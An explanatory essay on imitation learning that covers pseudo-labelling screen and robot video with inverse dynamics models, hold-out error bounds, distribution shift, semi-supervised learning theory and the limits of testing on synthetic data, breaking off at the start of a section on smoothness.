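# Unlabelled and synthetic data in imitation learning, and distribution shift that goes unmeasured

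## How imitation systems are built and tested

Imitation learning methods train a machine to reproduce behaviour shown in examples. A person drives a car, folds a towel or fills in a spreadsheet while instruments record what the person sees and does. A model then learns to produce the same actions in the same situations. Engineers use imitation learning for robots, self-driving cars and software agents, which are programs that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The approach is appealing because most people can demonstrate a task far more easily than they can write rules for it.

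The simplest version is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The data consist of N pairs, each holding an observation s and the action a that the demonstrator took on seeing it. The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy, written π, and training looks for the policy that minimises

−(1/N) Σ log π(a_i | s_i).

In words, training favours the policy that gives the highest probability to what the demonstrators actually did.

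Recordings that include the actions are scarce. According to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*, the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks holds only 3,500 hours. Video without recorded actions is plentiful, and simulators and generative models can produce more examples. Developers therefore supplement a small set of real demonstrations with a much larger amount of this other data, then estimate how often the finished system will go wrong. They usually base this estimate on data from the same sources as the training data, and it may not hold once people start using the system.

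### One pipeline from start to finish

*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a software agent built in this way. The agent receives a screenshot and outputs the next action, which may be a click at some position, a scroll or typed text.

The starting data was 154 hours of screen video from OpenCUA, a project whose recording tool captures the screen along with a timestamped log of mouse and keyboard events. The log holds about 772,000 events, more than half of them clicks. Because the computer logged each action, nobody has to infer the actions from the video.

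They used these recordings to train a labeller, a model that guesses the missing actions in video that has no log. One part finds when an action happened and names its type, and another fills in details such as the position of a click. The labeller is an inverse dynamics model, which infers an action from the frames before and after it. A policy learns π(a | s), while an inverse dynamics model learns h(a | s, s′), where s′ is the later observation.

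The extra frame makes the problem much easier. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, which describes a larger system of similar design, gives the example that if a "K" appears on the screen, someone very probably pressed the K key. Predicting that keystroke from the earlier screen alone would require knowing what the person intended to write. Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* that the inverse function tends to be simpler and less random than the demonstrator's policy. Training a good labeller may therefore take less labelled data than training a good policy.

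Lu and colleagues then collected 55,000 unlabelled videos, about 10,000 hours, from YouTube. They searched for phrases such as "Excel tutorial" and added whole channels when at least 80% of the sampled videos passed inspection. A cursor detector cut the collection to 7,377 hours in which someone was visibly operating a computer. They ran the labeller on 39,000 videos and obtained 1.52 million steps, each with a pseudo-label (a label supplied by a model). Standard Intelligence has since used the same method, training a labeller on 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings and applying it to a corpus of 11 million hours.

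The synthetic part of the software agent's data is modest. GPT-5 wrote a short "inner monologue" before each action, giving a reason for it based on the screenshots, the inferred action and the video's transcript. Robot developers generate whole demonstrations. For the humanoid model in *GR00T N1* (2025), Nvidia tuned video generators on 88 hours of teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. It then used them to produce 827 hours of artificial robot video from existing opening frames and new instructions, and an inverse dynamics model supplied the actions. In 11 hours of computing, a simulator added 780,000 trajectories, which Nvidia equates to 6,500 hours of human demonstration.

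Lu and colleagues trained their policy first on 26 billion tokens (the units in which such models process text and images), nearly all from the web videos, and then on 8 billion tokens of human demonstrations. They compared versions trained on none, half and all of the web video. Developers use this sort of comparison to choose which version to release. After release, the system works on other people's screens instead of the developer's data.

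The generator of a dataset is the process it comes from: a simulator, a generative model, or a fixed group of people with fixed equipment. For the software agent the generators are these:

| Data | Generator | Source of the answers | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 154 hours of screen video | OpenCUA's demonstrators and recording tool | Event log | Training the labeller |
| 39,000 tutorial videos | YouTube tutorial makers | The labeller | First training stage |
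| Inner monologues | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | First training stage |
| 8 billion tokens of demonstrations | Demonstrators for OpenCUA and a second project, AGUVIS | Human annotation | Second training stage |
| AgentNetBench, 100 tasks on Windows and macOS | OpenCUA's demonstrators | Demonstrated actions, refined by hand | Test |
| OSWorld-Verified, 369 tasks on Ubuntu | Separate task writers | Scripts that check the outcome | Test |

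OpenCUA's demonstrators appear in three of the six rows because their demonstrations trained the labeller, supplied much of the final training stage and provided one of the two tests, AgentNetBench. AgentNetBench is therefore close to a same-source test. OSWorld-Verified is close to a withheld-source test, although the training mix included pointer exercises from a related dataset, OSWorld-G. With the web video added, the agent's score rose from 64.1% to 69.3% of steps on AgentNetBench and from 9.3% to 15.8% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified. Because one score counts single steps and the other counts whole tasks, the gap between them doesn't measure distribution shift.

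### What a hold-out estimates

A hold-out is a portion of the development data that the developer keeps out of training. The estimated error is the fraction of the n hold-out examples that the policy gets wrong. The true error is the probability that the policy gets a new case wrong. Each hold-out example works like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with that probability, so the estimate varies around the true error, and varies less as n grows.

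Hoeffding's inequality limits the scatter. For any margin e,

P(|estimated error − true error| ≥ e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²).

Call the right-hand side d and solve for e. With probability at least 1 − d, the estimate then lies within

sqrt(ln(2/d) / (2n))

of the true error. Take n = 10,000 and d = 0.05. The logarithm of 40 is about 3.69, dividing by 20,000 gives 0.000184, and the square root of that is 0.0136. So with 95% probability the estimate is off by no more than about 1.4 percentage points.

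The margin does not depend on the size of the model, the difficulty of the task or how training went. The formula works for any true error, so the margin is wider than it needs to be when errors are very rare or very common. Small tests leave much wider margins. Lu and colleagues had reviewers check 500 of their labeller's answers, which gives a margin of 6 points. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* presents another labeller for screen recordings and relies on 44 verified clips, which would give a margin of 20 points on any simple success rate.

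The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

1. The hold-out examples are independent of one another.
2. They come from the deployment distribution, meaning the inputs and correct answers that the system will meet in use.
3. Their labels are correct.
4. Nobody used them to choose the policy under test.

Google similarly states, in a blog post on machine-learning competitions, that a hold-out score accurately estimates performance on the distribution that produced the data, and only if the model is independent of the hold-out. That distribution is easily confused with the deployment distribution. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the distribution that produced the data, but the claim that the deployment distribution is the same comes from the developer.

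### Where the pipeline breaks the assumptions

The assumption that examples are independent usually fails first, during data collection. Demonstrations come as long recordings, which developers cut into shorter pieces; Lu and colleagues cut their labeller's training video into ten-second clips. Neighbouring clips share a person, a program and a desktop, so a thousand clips from one afternoon carry much less information than a thousand clips from a thousand people. AgentNetBench scores individual steps, but the steps belong to 100 tasks. If each task counts as one draw, the margin is nearly 14 points however many steps the tasks contain. A careless split can also put clips from the same recording in both the training set and the hold-out, so the hold-out contains near-copies of what the model has already learned.

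The labeller can get labels wrong. On 23 hours of held-out recordings, the part that detects actions found about 70% of the logged events but only 8% of single key presses, and 88% of all its detections were right. Unseen YouTube videos have no log, so reviewers judged whether each inferred action would plausibly have produced the change on the screen, and passed 65.8% of the 500 they examined. Lu and colleagues consider this accuracy good enough for training, and the later gains on both benchmarks support that view. The labeller's errors would be a serious problem for testing. Suppose a developer scored a policy against pseudo-labels on a task with one right answer per case. The measured error would be how often the policy disagreed with the labeller, which could differ from the true error by as much as the labeller's own error rate. A policy that matched the labeller exactly, including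 its mistakes, would get a perfect score. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem because neither of their benchmarks takes its answers from the labeller.

Robot projects handle the same weakness by correcting and filtering the labels. *RynnWorld-Latent* (2026) classes its inferred joint movements as pseudo-labels, not true robot commands, and filters them before training. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), the labeller places the wrist less accurately than a separate reconstruction of the human hand does, so the developers recompute the wrist position and keep only the labeller's finger joints. These measures improve the training data, but the labels are still estimates, and a test needs a record of what happened.

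Unlabelled and synthetic data both cast doubt on the assumption about the deployment distribution. Morin and colleagues assume in their analysis that the labelled and unlabelled examples are independent draws from one expert's behaviour. That simplification is reasonable for a proof, but the software agent's data don't satisfy it, because the labelled examples come from volunteers or contractors with a logging tool and the unlabelled ones come from YouTube presenters. The presenters also aren't a random sample of computer users. About 36% of the collected videos cover operations in the operating system itself, and a presenter who has rehearsed a task probably gets lost less often than the people watching.

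Synthetic examples share the limits of whatever produced them. Nvidia's generated videos show new movements, but they start from existing Nvidia frames, so they add less variety of rooms and camera positions than the tenfold increase in hours might suggest. Simulators can also get the physics wrong. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot learned to hammer a nail with an awkward grip that would probably fail in reality, partly because the simulator didn't model friction perfectly. Held-out test data from the same simulator would have the same friction errors, so testing on it wouldn't reveal the problem with the grip.

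Choosing a version breaks the fourth assumption. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the problem to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be picked. Suppose 100 versions of a policy all have a true error of 10% and are tested on a hold-out set of 10,000 examples. Each measured error has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the versions' luck were independent, the best of them would show an error of about 9.25%, and the apparent improvement would be entirely due to chance. For k versions fixed in advance, replacing ln(2/d) with ln(2k/d) corrects the bound for this selection. With k = 100, the margin grows from 1.4 points to 2.0.

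Repeated selection seems to do less harm in practice than one might expect. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) cites work in which researchers built a fresh test set for an old benchmark. The newer models that led on the old test also led on the new one, although they had had more time to adapt to the old one. Part of the reason may be that competing models resemble each other. Seldin similarly notes that similar rules tend to benefit from chance on the same data, so one of them is less likely to win by chance. Of the four assumptions, this is probably the least harmful to violate, as long as the hold-out is large.

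Release tests the second assumption again, sometimes through details nobody thought of as data, such as lag. Standard Intelligence's model was trained without lag, so the company cut the delay between screen and action to 11 milliseconds to keep its evaluations close to training conditions. Users on slow connections will have longer delays, which were absent from training. Small errors by the policy can also lead it into situations that no demonstrator recorded, as *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) describes.

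### Changed inputs and changed answers

Distribution shift is any difference between the development and deployment distributions. Write x for an input and y for its correct answer. Their joint distribution splits into two factors,

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x),

where p(x) describes how often each input occurs and p(y | x) describes which answer is right for it. Either factor can change.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. The software agent's demonstrations come from Windows, macOS and Android, while OSWorld-Verified runs on Ubuntu. The windows and icons look different, but the correct next click for a given Ubuntu screenshot doesn't depend on whether the developers collected similar ones. An ideal policy would perform just as well on Ubuntu, but a policy trained on finite data does worse wherever the task requires something it had no chance to learn.

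When the correct answers change, p(y | x) differs. Suppose an update to a spreadsheet program changes a keyboard shortcut but not the screen's appearance. An agent trained on older recordings will press the old keys, and it would be wrong even if it copied the demonstrators perfectly. Lu and colleagues excluded videos more than five years old so that the interfaces shown would still be relevant. This guards against both changed answers and outdated screens.

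An update that moves a menu and renames its commands produces both kinds of change, but they require different evidence. A developer can compare old and new screenshots without knowing the right action for any of them. A reassigned shortcut doesn't appear in the screenshots, so somebody has to find out what the correct keys now are.

### What a random split guarantees

Researchers usually make a hold-out set by shuffling one dataset and setting part of it aside. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the division into training and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Every example has the same chance of being held out, so the training set and hold-out set differ only by chance, and these differences shrink as the dataset grows. This is true whether the dataset is a faithful sample of the world or the output of a broken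 simulator.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator produces nine tenths of the cases that occur in use, in their proper proportions, and none of the remaining tenth. A policy trained on its output makes errors on 5% of the covered cases and 60% of the others, so its error in use is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%. A test on 10,000 examples held out at random from the generator's output will put the error near 5%. A test on a million will also put it near 5%, with a margin of error one tenth as wide. Both tests measure error only on the covered cases, so a developer who looked only at the margin would be more confident in the larger test's result, even though it is less than half the error in use.

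Pooling several sources before the split doesn't remove the problem. If Lu and colleagues had mixed all their training data and held out a random tenth, about three quarters of the held-out tokens would have come from YouTube tutorials, because that was their share of the full data. Tutorials would have had the same weight in the score, regardless of what the agent's eventual users do.

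## Theory: what unlabelled data adds when nothing has shifted

This section assumes that the labelled demonstrations, the unlabelled recordings and the cases the system will meet in use all come from one distribution. Even then, unlabelled data can't fully replace labelled data. A large amount of it greatly reduces the variance of an error estimate, but whether the estimate is correct depends on the source of the labels used to compute it.

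### More data removes only the sampling error

An estimated error rate can miss the true one in two ways. Sampling error comes from the luck of the draw, so another sample would miss by a different amount. Bias is the part of the miss that would remain after averaging over every possible sample. The expected squared miss is

bias² + p(1 − p)/n,

where n is the number of independent examples and p is the rate that the test approaches as n grows. Only the second term contains n.

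In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a system to play the video game Minecraft using about 70,000 hours of web video, or about 5 billion frames at 20 frames a second. If every frame were an independent draw, Hoeffding's inequality would put the 95% margin on any error rate measured over them at 0.002 percentage points. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a more cautious count treats each hour as one draw, which gives a margin of half a percentage point. But the action labels came from an inverse dynamics model that was 90.6% accurate on key presses when tested, an error rate of 9.4%. Ten times as much video would cut the cautious margin to 0.16 points but would not correct any of that model's labelling errors.

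Suppose a policy disagrees with 5% of these pseudo-labels while its true error is 12%. The interval from 4.5% to 5.5% is a sound estimate of the disagreement rate, but a developer who mistakes it for the true error will be confident in the wrong number, and more video will only narrow the interval around it. Distribution shift misleads in the same way, as with the invented generator whose error was 5% in tests but 10.5% in use. Once data is abundant, label error and shift account for nearly all of the uncertainty about the true error.

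### What guessed labels reveal about the true error

Pseudo-labels still give some information about the policy's true error, E. D is the rate at which the policy disagrees with the pseudo-labels, and L is the labeller's error rate.

Whenever the policy is wrong, either it disagrees with the pseudo-label or it agrees with a pseudo-label that is wrong. So E can't exceed D + L. By the same reasoning, whenever the policy and the labeller disagree, at least one of them is wrong, which gives D ≤ E + L. And whenever the labeller is wrong, either the policy is wrong too or the two disagree, so L ≤ E + D. Together,

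|D − L| ≤ E ≤ D + L.

This is the triangle inequality, with the rate of disagreement as the distance. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) uses the same inequality in one of its proofs.

If the policy disagrees with the pseudo-labels on 5% of cases (D) and 10% of the pseudo-labels are wrong (L), the policy's true error lies between 5% and 15%. Out of 100 cases, the policy makes five mistakes if its five disagreements all fall on the ten wrong labels and it is right each time, because it still copies the other five. If its disagreements all fall on correct labels, it makes 15 mistakes, five of its own and ten copied from the labeller. If it disagreed with right and wrong labels at the same rate, the error would be between 14% and 14.5%, close to the top of the range.

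Where the policy's true error falls in the range depends on the kind of mistakes the labeller makes. If the labeller regularly confuses two keys, a policy trained on its output will probably learn the confusion, agree with the labeller on those cases and have a true error near the top of the range. If the mistakes are random slips, training on many examples can average them out. A perfect policy would then disagree with this labeller 10% of the time, and the inequality would allow any true error from 0% to 20%. A policy can therefore be better than its labeller, but the pseudo-labels alone aren't enough to prove it.

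L has to be the labeller's error on the recordings it labelled. Baker and colleagues measured their 90.6% accuracy on held-out recordings from paid contractors, while the 70,000 hours came from the web. They suggest that the contractors may have played differently or that their video may have looked different. If the labeller's error on web video were 20%, a disagreement of 5% would put the true error between 15% and 25%. The problem remains current because the 2026 survey *Agentic World Modeling* still presents inverse dynamics as the way to turn plentiful video into the action labels that behaviour cloning needs.

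Estimating L on the right recordings requires trusted labels. If nothing has shifted, a developer can get them from an audit sample, a small random sample of deployment cases with trusted labels. With 500 cases and a measured labeller error of 10%, the margin is 6 points, so L could be anywhere from 4% to 16%. If D = 5%, the policy's true error could then be anywhere from 0% to 21%. Scoring the policy directly on the same 500 cases would give a margin of 6 points either way, a tighter bound than the inequality gives even with billions of pseudo-labelled frames.

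### A bound from random labels

*RATT* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2021), short for "Randomly Assign, Train and Track", gives a way to bound the true error using unlabelled data and no labeller. In the simplest case, each input has two possible answers. The developer takes n examples with clean labels and m unlabelled inputs from the same distribution, labels each of the m by coin toss, and trains one model on both sets together.

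A model that has learned the real pattern will match the clean labels but only about half of the random ones, because nothing in the inputs predicts a random label. A model that has memorised its training data will match both. Low error on the clean data is therefore better evidence that a model has learned the pattern when it has failed to fit the random labels.

Let C be the trained model's error on the clean data and R its error on the randomly labelled data. For a model that makes the fewest possible mistakes on the combined set, with m smaller than n, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − d that

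true error ≤ C + (1 − 2R) + (√2·R + 2 + m/(2n)) · sqrt(ln(4/d)/m).

The proof starts with the points that were given the wrong label by coin toss, about half of those labelled this way. Training minimised mistakes on data that included these points, so apart from sampling error the model should fit their wrong labels at least as well as it would fit wrong labels on new inputs. Garg and colleagues show this by comparing the trained model with a second model, chosen to make the fewest mistakes on the correctly labelled training data together with the whole population of mislabelled cases. The trained model does at least as well as the second model on the training set, and the second does at least as well as the trained model when the population replaces the mislabelled training points. Since the choice of the second model doesn't depend on which mislabelled points were drawn, its error on those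 points is close to its error on the population.

When there are only two possible labels, a model that disagrees with a wrong label is right. So if M is the model's error on the mislabelled training points, measured against their wrong labels, its true error is at most 1 − M plus a sampling term. M can't be measured directly because nobody knows which random labels are wrong, but about half of them are, so R is roughly the average of M and the error on the correctly labelled half. That half resembles the clean data, so its error is close to C. This gives M ≈ 2R − C, and therefore 1 − M ≈ C + 1 − 2R.

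Suppose a model is trained on 50,000 clean examples and 10,000 randomly labelled ones, and gets 2% of the clean labels and 48% of the random labels wrong. Then M is about 94%, which means the model memorised about 6% of the wrong labels, and the first two terms of the bound come to 2% + 4% = 6%. For d = 0.05, the last term is 2.78 × 0.0209, or 5.8%, so the true error is below about 11.8% with 95% probability. If the model had memorised every random label, R would be zero and the bound would be at least 100%.

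A hold-out of 10,000 labelled examples would give a margin of 1.4 points, so it is the better choice for a developer who can spare that many. Garg and colleagues don't offer their method as a general replacement for hold-outs. The method can also use only a limited amount of unlabelled data, because its theorem requires fewer randomly labelled examples than clean ones. Baker and colleagues trained their labeller on 1,962 hours of labelled video and had 70,000 unlabelled hours, so they could have used only a small part of their web video with this method.

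The bound is weaker when there are k possible answers instead of two. The middle term becomes (k − 1) − kR, and the constant in the sampling term grows with k. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the leading terms give a lower bound of 76.4% on the accuracy of one network, which measured 88.9%. The sampling term subtracts another 30.7 points, leaving a guarantee of about 46%. A software agent chooses among far more than ten actions, which would make the constant in the sampling term larger.

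The proof covers models that exactly minimise the number of mistakes, and a related theorem covers linear models trained by gradient descent under a stability condition. For deep networks, Garg and colleagues have to assume the first step of the proof, that the network fits the mislabelled training points at least as well as new mislabelled points. They give reasons to believe this assumption, and test accuracy never fell below the bound in their experiments.

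For imitation, the bigger worry is the assumption that the clean and unlabelled inputs share one distribution. The experiments on real images and text met this assumption because their unlabelled inputs were labelled examples with the labels removed. But a model may easily tell contractors' recordings from web video. It could then memorise the right answers for the contractors' screens and give one fixed answer for every web screen. It would match all the clean labels and about half the random ones, so C would be 0% and R about 50%. The formula would put the error near zero, but the model could be wrong on most web screens.

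### When unlabelled inputs improve learning

Unlabelled inputs might also improve the policy itself. This is the aim of semi-supervised learning, which uses both labelled and unlabelled examples. Theorists have mostly asked how many fewer labels a learner needs if it knows p(x), the distribution of inputs.

Ben-David and colleagues gave the learner perfect knowledge of p(x), as if it had unlimited unlabelled data, and studied a simple kind of rule. Each input is a number, and the right answer is "yes" up to some cutoff and "no" above it. An ordinary learner can put its cutoff at the highest "yes" it has seen. A learner that knows p(x) can put the cutoff where it halves the probability between the highest "yes" and the lowest "no". For an error below 1% with 95% confidence, the guarantees require 300 labels for the first method and 185 for the second. The ratio approaches two as the required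 confidence rises, and the proofs show that no other semi-supervised method can do much better in the worst case.

The saving is small because the shape of a smooth p(x) gives no clue to where the cutoff is. One can stretch the number line like a rubber band until the inputs are evenly spread, and any cutoff on the old line becomes a cutoff on the new one, so all smooth distributions are equally hard. Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that a learner can save at most a constant factor for any class of rules. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) later presented a result suggesting otherwise, and *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues, 2019) still described the conditions for an improvement as not fully understood.

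Much larger savings are possible if the inputs and answers have a known link. One possible link is the cluster assumption, that inputs in the same dense clump have the same or similar answers. *Unlabeled data* (Singh, Nowak and Zhu, 2008) shows that the benefit then depends on how wide the gap between clumps is. Suppose a square with sides of length 1 contains 100 labelled points and ten billion unlabelled ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the labelled points are about 0.1 apart and the unlabelled ones 0.00001 apart. If the gap is 0.3 wide, the labelled points already reveal it. If it is 0.01 wide, only the unlabelled points reveal it, so they help. If it is narrower than 0.00001, neither set reveals it.

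The improvement can be large. For a fairly smooth function in two dimensions, 100 times as many labels cut the squared error about 22-fold for a learner that can identify the clumps and 10-fold for one that can't. But the guarantee assumes far more than n^(2q) unlabelled points, where n is the number of labels and q is the number of dimensions. With 100 labels, that means far more than 100 million points in two dimensions and 10^40 in ten. Far fewer may be enough for real data, though a screenshot has a great many dimensions.

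The cluster assumption can also mislead. Ben-David and colleagues describe two bell-shaped groups of different widths, each with its own label. The best boundary between them has an error of about 17%, compared with about 21% for a boundary through the emptiest region. They also point out that nobody has a reliable way to check the assumption on a given problem. The assumption looks doubtful for a software agent, because two nearly identical screens showing the same dialogue box may require "Save" on one and "Cancel" on the other.

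### Causes, effects and unlabelled inputs

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) offer a way to predict when p(x) and p(y | x) are linked. They assume that the distribution of a cause contains no information about the mechanism that turns it into an effect. If the input x causes the answer y, that mechanism is p(y | x), which is what the learner has to estimate. More unlabelled inputs improve its estimate of p(x) but not of p(y | x), so they call semi-supervised learning "pointless" in this case.

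The situation changes if the answer causes the input. When someone writes the digit 7, the intention to write a 7 produces the image. The distribution of images is then

p(x) = Σ p(y) p(x | y),

with the sum running over the digits. Each digit contributes its own clump of images, so unlabelled images can show where the clumps lie. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) puts the conclusion carefully: in this direction an improvement is possible in principle.

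Schölkopf and colleagues tested the idea against published results, though they proved no theorems. In seven regression datasets where they judged the answer to be a cause of the inputs, unlabelled data reduced the error every time. The p-value was 0.0156, the lowest that a two-sided version of their test can give with seven datasets. In nine datasets where the inputs caused the answer, unlabelled data usually helped little, and the p-value was 0.6523. Nine datasets are too few to rule out a small benefit, and the researchers sorted the datasets by judgement, although they did so before the analysis. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results for language processing. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) notes that people don't always know which variable is the cause, though in medicine it is often clear that an illness causes its symptoms.

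### Why later frames help

This argument may also apply to video. What the demonstrator sees on the screen causes the action, and the action causes the next screen. Behaviour cloning predicts an effect from its cause, while an inverse dynamics model can also work back from effect to cause. The second task is much easier. Baker and colleagues found that their inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a behaviour cloning model trained on the same recordings.

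The labeller had an advantage because each of its inputs contained more information about the action. The causal argument doesn't explain this result, because it concerns the value of extra unlabelled inputs, and both models in the comparison learned from labelled recordings.

Suppose that a player is equally likely to turn left or right, and that 90% of turns visibly change the next frame. From the earlier frame alone, the best possible guess is wrong half the time. With the later frame, a labeller can identify the 90% and has to guess the rest, so its error is 5%. Information theory measures the gain as

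H(a | s) − H(a | s, s′),

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Here it falls from 1 bit to 0.1. The gain can never be negative, and it doesn't depend on which variable is the cause. A recording of the player saying "left" just before turning would help just as much, even though the plan behind the words is a cause of the turn. Causal direction matters indirectly, because a screen recording captures many of an action's effects and few of the thoughts that led to it. The labeller's function is probably also simpler, as Morin and colleagues argued.

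Web video can be very useful even though the theory of unlabelled inputs is discouraging, because that theory deals with inputs that come with no evidence about their answers, such as separate screenshots. In a video, the next frame is evidence about the action, so a labeller can add information about p(a | s) that the screenshots alone lack. The distribution of separate screenshots still contains some information about the demonstrator's behaviour, because the demonstrator's earlier actions help determine which screens appear later. This weakens the causal argument against learning from separate screenshots.

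Later frames don't make the policy's own task any more predictable. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, relies on the identity

Σ p(s′ | s) p(a | s, s′) = p(a | s),

with the sum running over possible later frames. If players at some junction turn left 60% of the time, the later frame shows which way each of them went, but the ideal policy at the junction is still 60% left and 40% right. Given unlimited data and perfect training, the policy has the same target with or without later frames.

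Some actions leave no trace, so the labeller has to guess. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) warns that methods of this kind tend to favour a single action where several are possible, which skews the policy. Suppose the hidden actions are 60% left and 40% right. A labeller that always picks the likelier action gets 40% of them wrong and trains the policy to always go left. Baker and colleagues instead draw each pseudo-label at random from the labeller's probabilities. If those probabilities are accurate, 48% of the labels are wrong, but they keep the 60/40 split. Random drawing is therefore better for training a policy, but it is worse for scoring one because the larger labeller error widens the range in which the policy's true error could lie.

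## Theory: what no test on the generator's own data can show

Suppose a system answers 98% of cases correctly on held-out data from the generator that produced its training data, and 20% of the inputs in deployment are ones the generator never produces. If the system is equally accurate on the other 80%, they contribute 0.8 × 98 = 78.4 points to deployment accuracy. The missing inputs can contribute anything from 0 to 20 points, so deployment accuracy lies between 78.4% and 98.4%.

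More synthetic test data doesn't narrow the range of possible accuracies. If the generator leaves out a share u of cases and accuracy on the rest is A, overall accuracy can be anywhere from (1 − u)A to (1 − u)A + u, a range of width u. For example, if u were 40%, a score of 98% on the rest would allow any overall accuracy from 58.8% to 98.8%. The developer may not know u, because the generator's output doesn't show what it leaves out.

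Labelling a few of the uncovered inputs helps far more, but those inputs have to come from deployment. With 100 of them chosen at random, Hoeffding's inequality would give a 95% margin of 13.6 points for accuracy on that fifth of the cases, which is 2.7 points of the overall accuracy.

### When the generator covers deployment

*When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) proves when good results on synthetic data carry over to real data and when they need not. It considers yes/no questions and assumes covariate shift, so each input has the same probability of a "yes" in both distributions. The theorems concern excess error, which is how much a classifier's error exceeds that of the best possible classifier. Imitation is harder because a policy chooses among many actions, and its actions affect the inputs it receives later. The positive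 results may therefore not apply to imitation, but the negative results do, because a yes/no decision is a special case of choosing an action.

The favourable case depends on the density ratio,

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

where p(x) describes how often input x occurs in deployment and q(x) how often the generator produces it. If a certain dialogue box fills 5% of users' screens and 1% of generated ones, its density ratio is 5. When the ratio never exceeds some number M,

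deployment error ≤ M × error on the generator's distribution,

because each mistake counts at most M times as heavily in deployment. With M = 5 and an error of 2% on the generator's data, the error in use can't exceed 10%.

Odunlami and colleagues apply the same reasoning to learning rates, which describe how fast the excess error falls as the training set grows. When training and deployment data share one distribution, their bound on the excess error is proportional to

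sqrt(a + c/√n),

where n is the number of training examples, a measures how far the best model in the chosen family falls short of the true odds, and c depends on the family's complexity and the required confidence. If the density ratio has an upper limit, the same expression bounds the excess error in deployment, with a larger constant in front.

A bound also exists when the ratio can grow without limit, as long as the average of its s-th power over the generator's output is finite for some s above 1, but this bound shrinks more slowly as data is added. For s = 2, a fourth root replaces the square root. If a is negligible, halving the bound then takes 256 times as much data, compared with 16 times when the ratio has a limit.

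Odunlami and colleagues tested the favourable case on a toy problem, with synthetic points spread over a disk and real points over a ring inside it. Networks trained on either kind of data improved at a similar rate when tested on real points. With small training sets, results from synthetic data varied much more, because few of the points might happen to land in the ring. Synthetic training sets should therefore be much larger than real ones, which is usually feasible.

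The density ratio exists only if the generator gives some probability to everything that happens in deployment, since otherwise q(x) is zero somewhere p(x) isn't. Two older kinds of image generator, variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, build each picture from a fairly short list of random numbers. Their output probably fills only a thin slice of the space of possible pictures, like a sheet of paper in a room. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, may give every picture some small probability, so it is less clear whether they leave such gaps. Odunlami and colleagues conclude that a developer can hardly verify coverage in any realistic setting.

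### When inputs are missing

Two distributions are singular to each other if some set of inputs has probability 1 under one and probability 0 under the other. In the opening example, only the missing 20% of deployment is singular to the generator. Any deployment distribution splits into a covered part and a singular part, though either may be empty.

A perverse classifier could give the best answer to every covered input and the opposite answer to every uncovered one. It would differ from the ideal classifier only on inputs that the generator produces with probability zero, so the two would have the same error on the generator's data. Odunlami and colleagues prove that if a model family contains a model that disagrees with the perverse classifier on at most a fraction e of each distribution, then that model's synthetic error is within e of the best possible and its error on the uncovered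 part is within e of the worst possible. Unlimited synthetic data would not help, because nothing computed from it can distinguish the perverse classifier from the ideal one.

In the opening example, such a model would be about 78.4% accurate in use. If the generator covered none of the deployment inputs, and every input had one clearly correct answer, a model with almost no errors on synthetic data could be wrong on almost every real case. More flexible model families can approximate the perverse classifier more easily, so the worst case is worse for larger networks.

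A model can answer correctly on synthetic data and incorrectly on real data even when the two look almost identical. A common measure of likeness is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose that real and synthetic screenshots match except that one corner pixel is a single shade darker in the real ones. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, the Wasserstein distance is about 0.004. Yet the two sets of pictures don't overlap, and a model could answer correctly when that pixel is light and incorrectly when it is dark. Such a model is possible at any distance above zero, however small.

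Anyone who knew about the pixel could also tell real screenshots from synthetic ones without error. In general, two distributions are singular exactly when some rule separates them perfectly. If they are singular, some set contains all of the real inputs and none of the synthetic ones (apart from events of probability zero), and the rule "classify an input as real if it is in the set" never fails. Conversely, if a rule never fails, the inputs it classifies as real form such a set.

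The equivalence holds for whole distributions and any possible rule. An experiment tests one trained classifier on a finite sample, so it can only suggest singularity. Suppose a classifier is right about 99% of the real inputs and 99% of the synthetic ones. The region it classifies as real then contains 99% of deployment inputs and 1% of the generator's output. The generator may still cover every deployment input, but the density ratio must reach at least 99 somewhere. A 2% error multiplied by 99 exceeds 100%, so the earlier guarantee is useless even with full coverage.

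Separability doesn't prove that a system will fail, though. The dark pixel has no bearing on the task, and nothing in ordinary training would push a model to use it. Classifiers that tell two datasets apart are a common tool for detecting shift, and their alarms need interpretation partly because the difference they detect may be irrelevant to the task.

### How smoothness restores a bound

The perverse model's output must change abruptly between a synthetic input and a nearby real one. Limiting how fast the output can change with the input rules this out.

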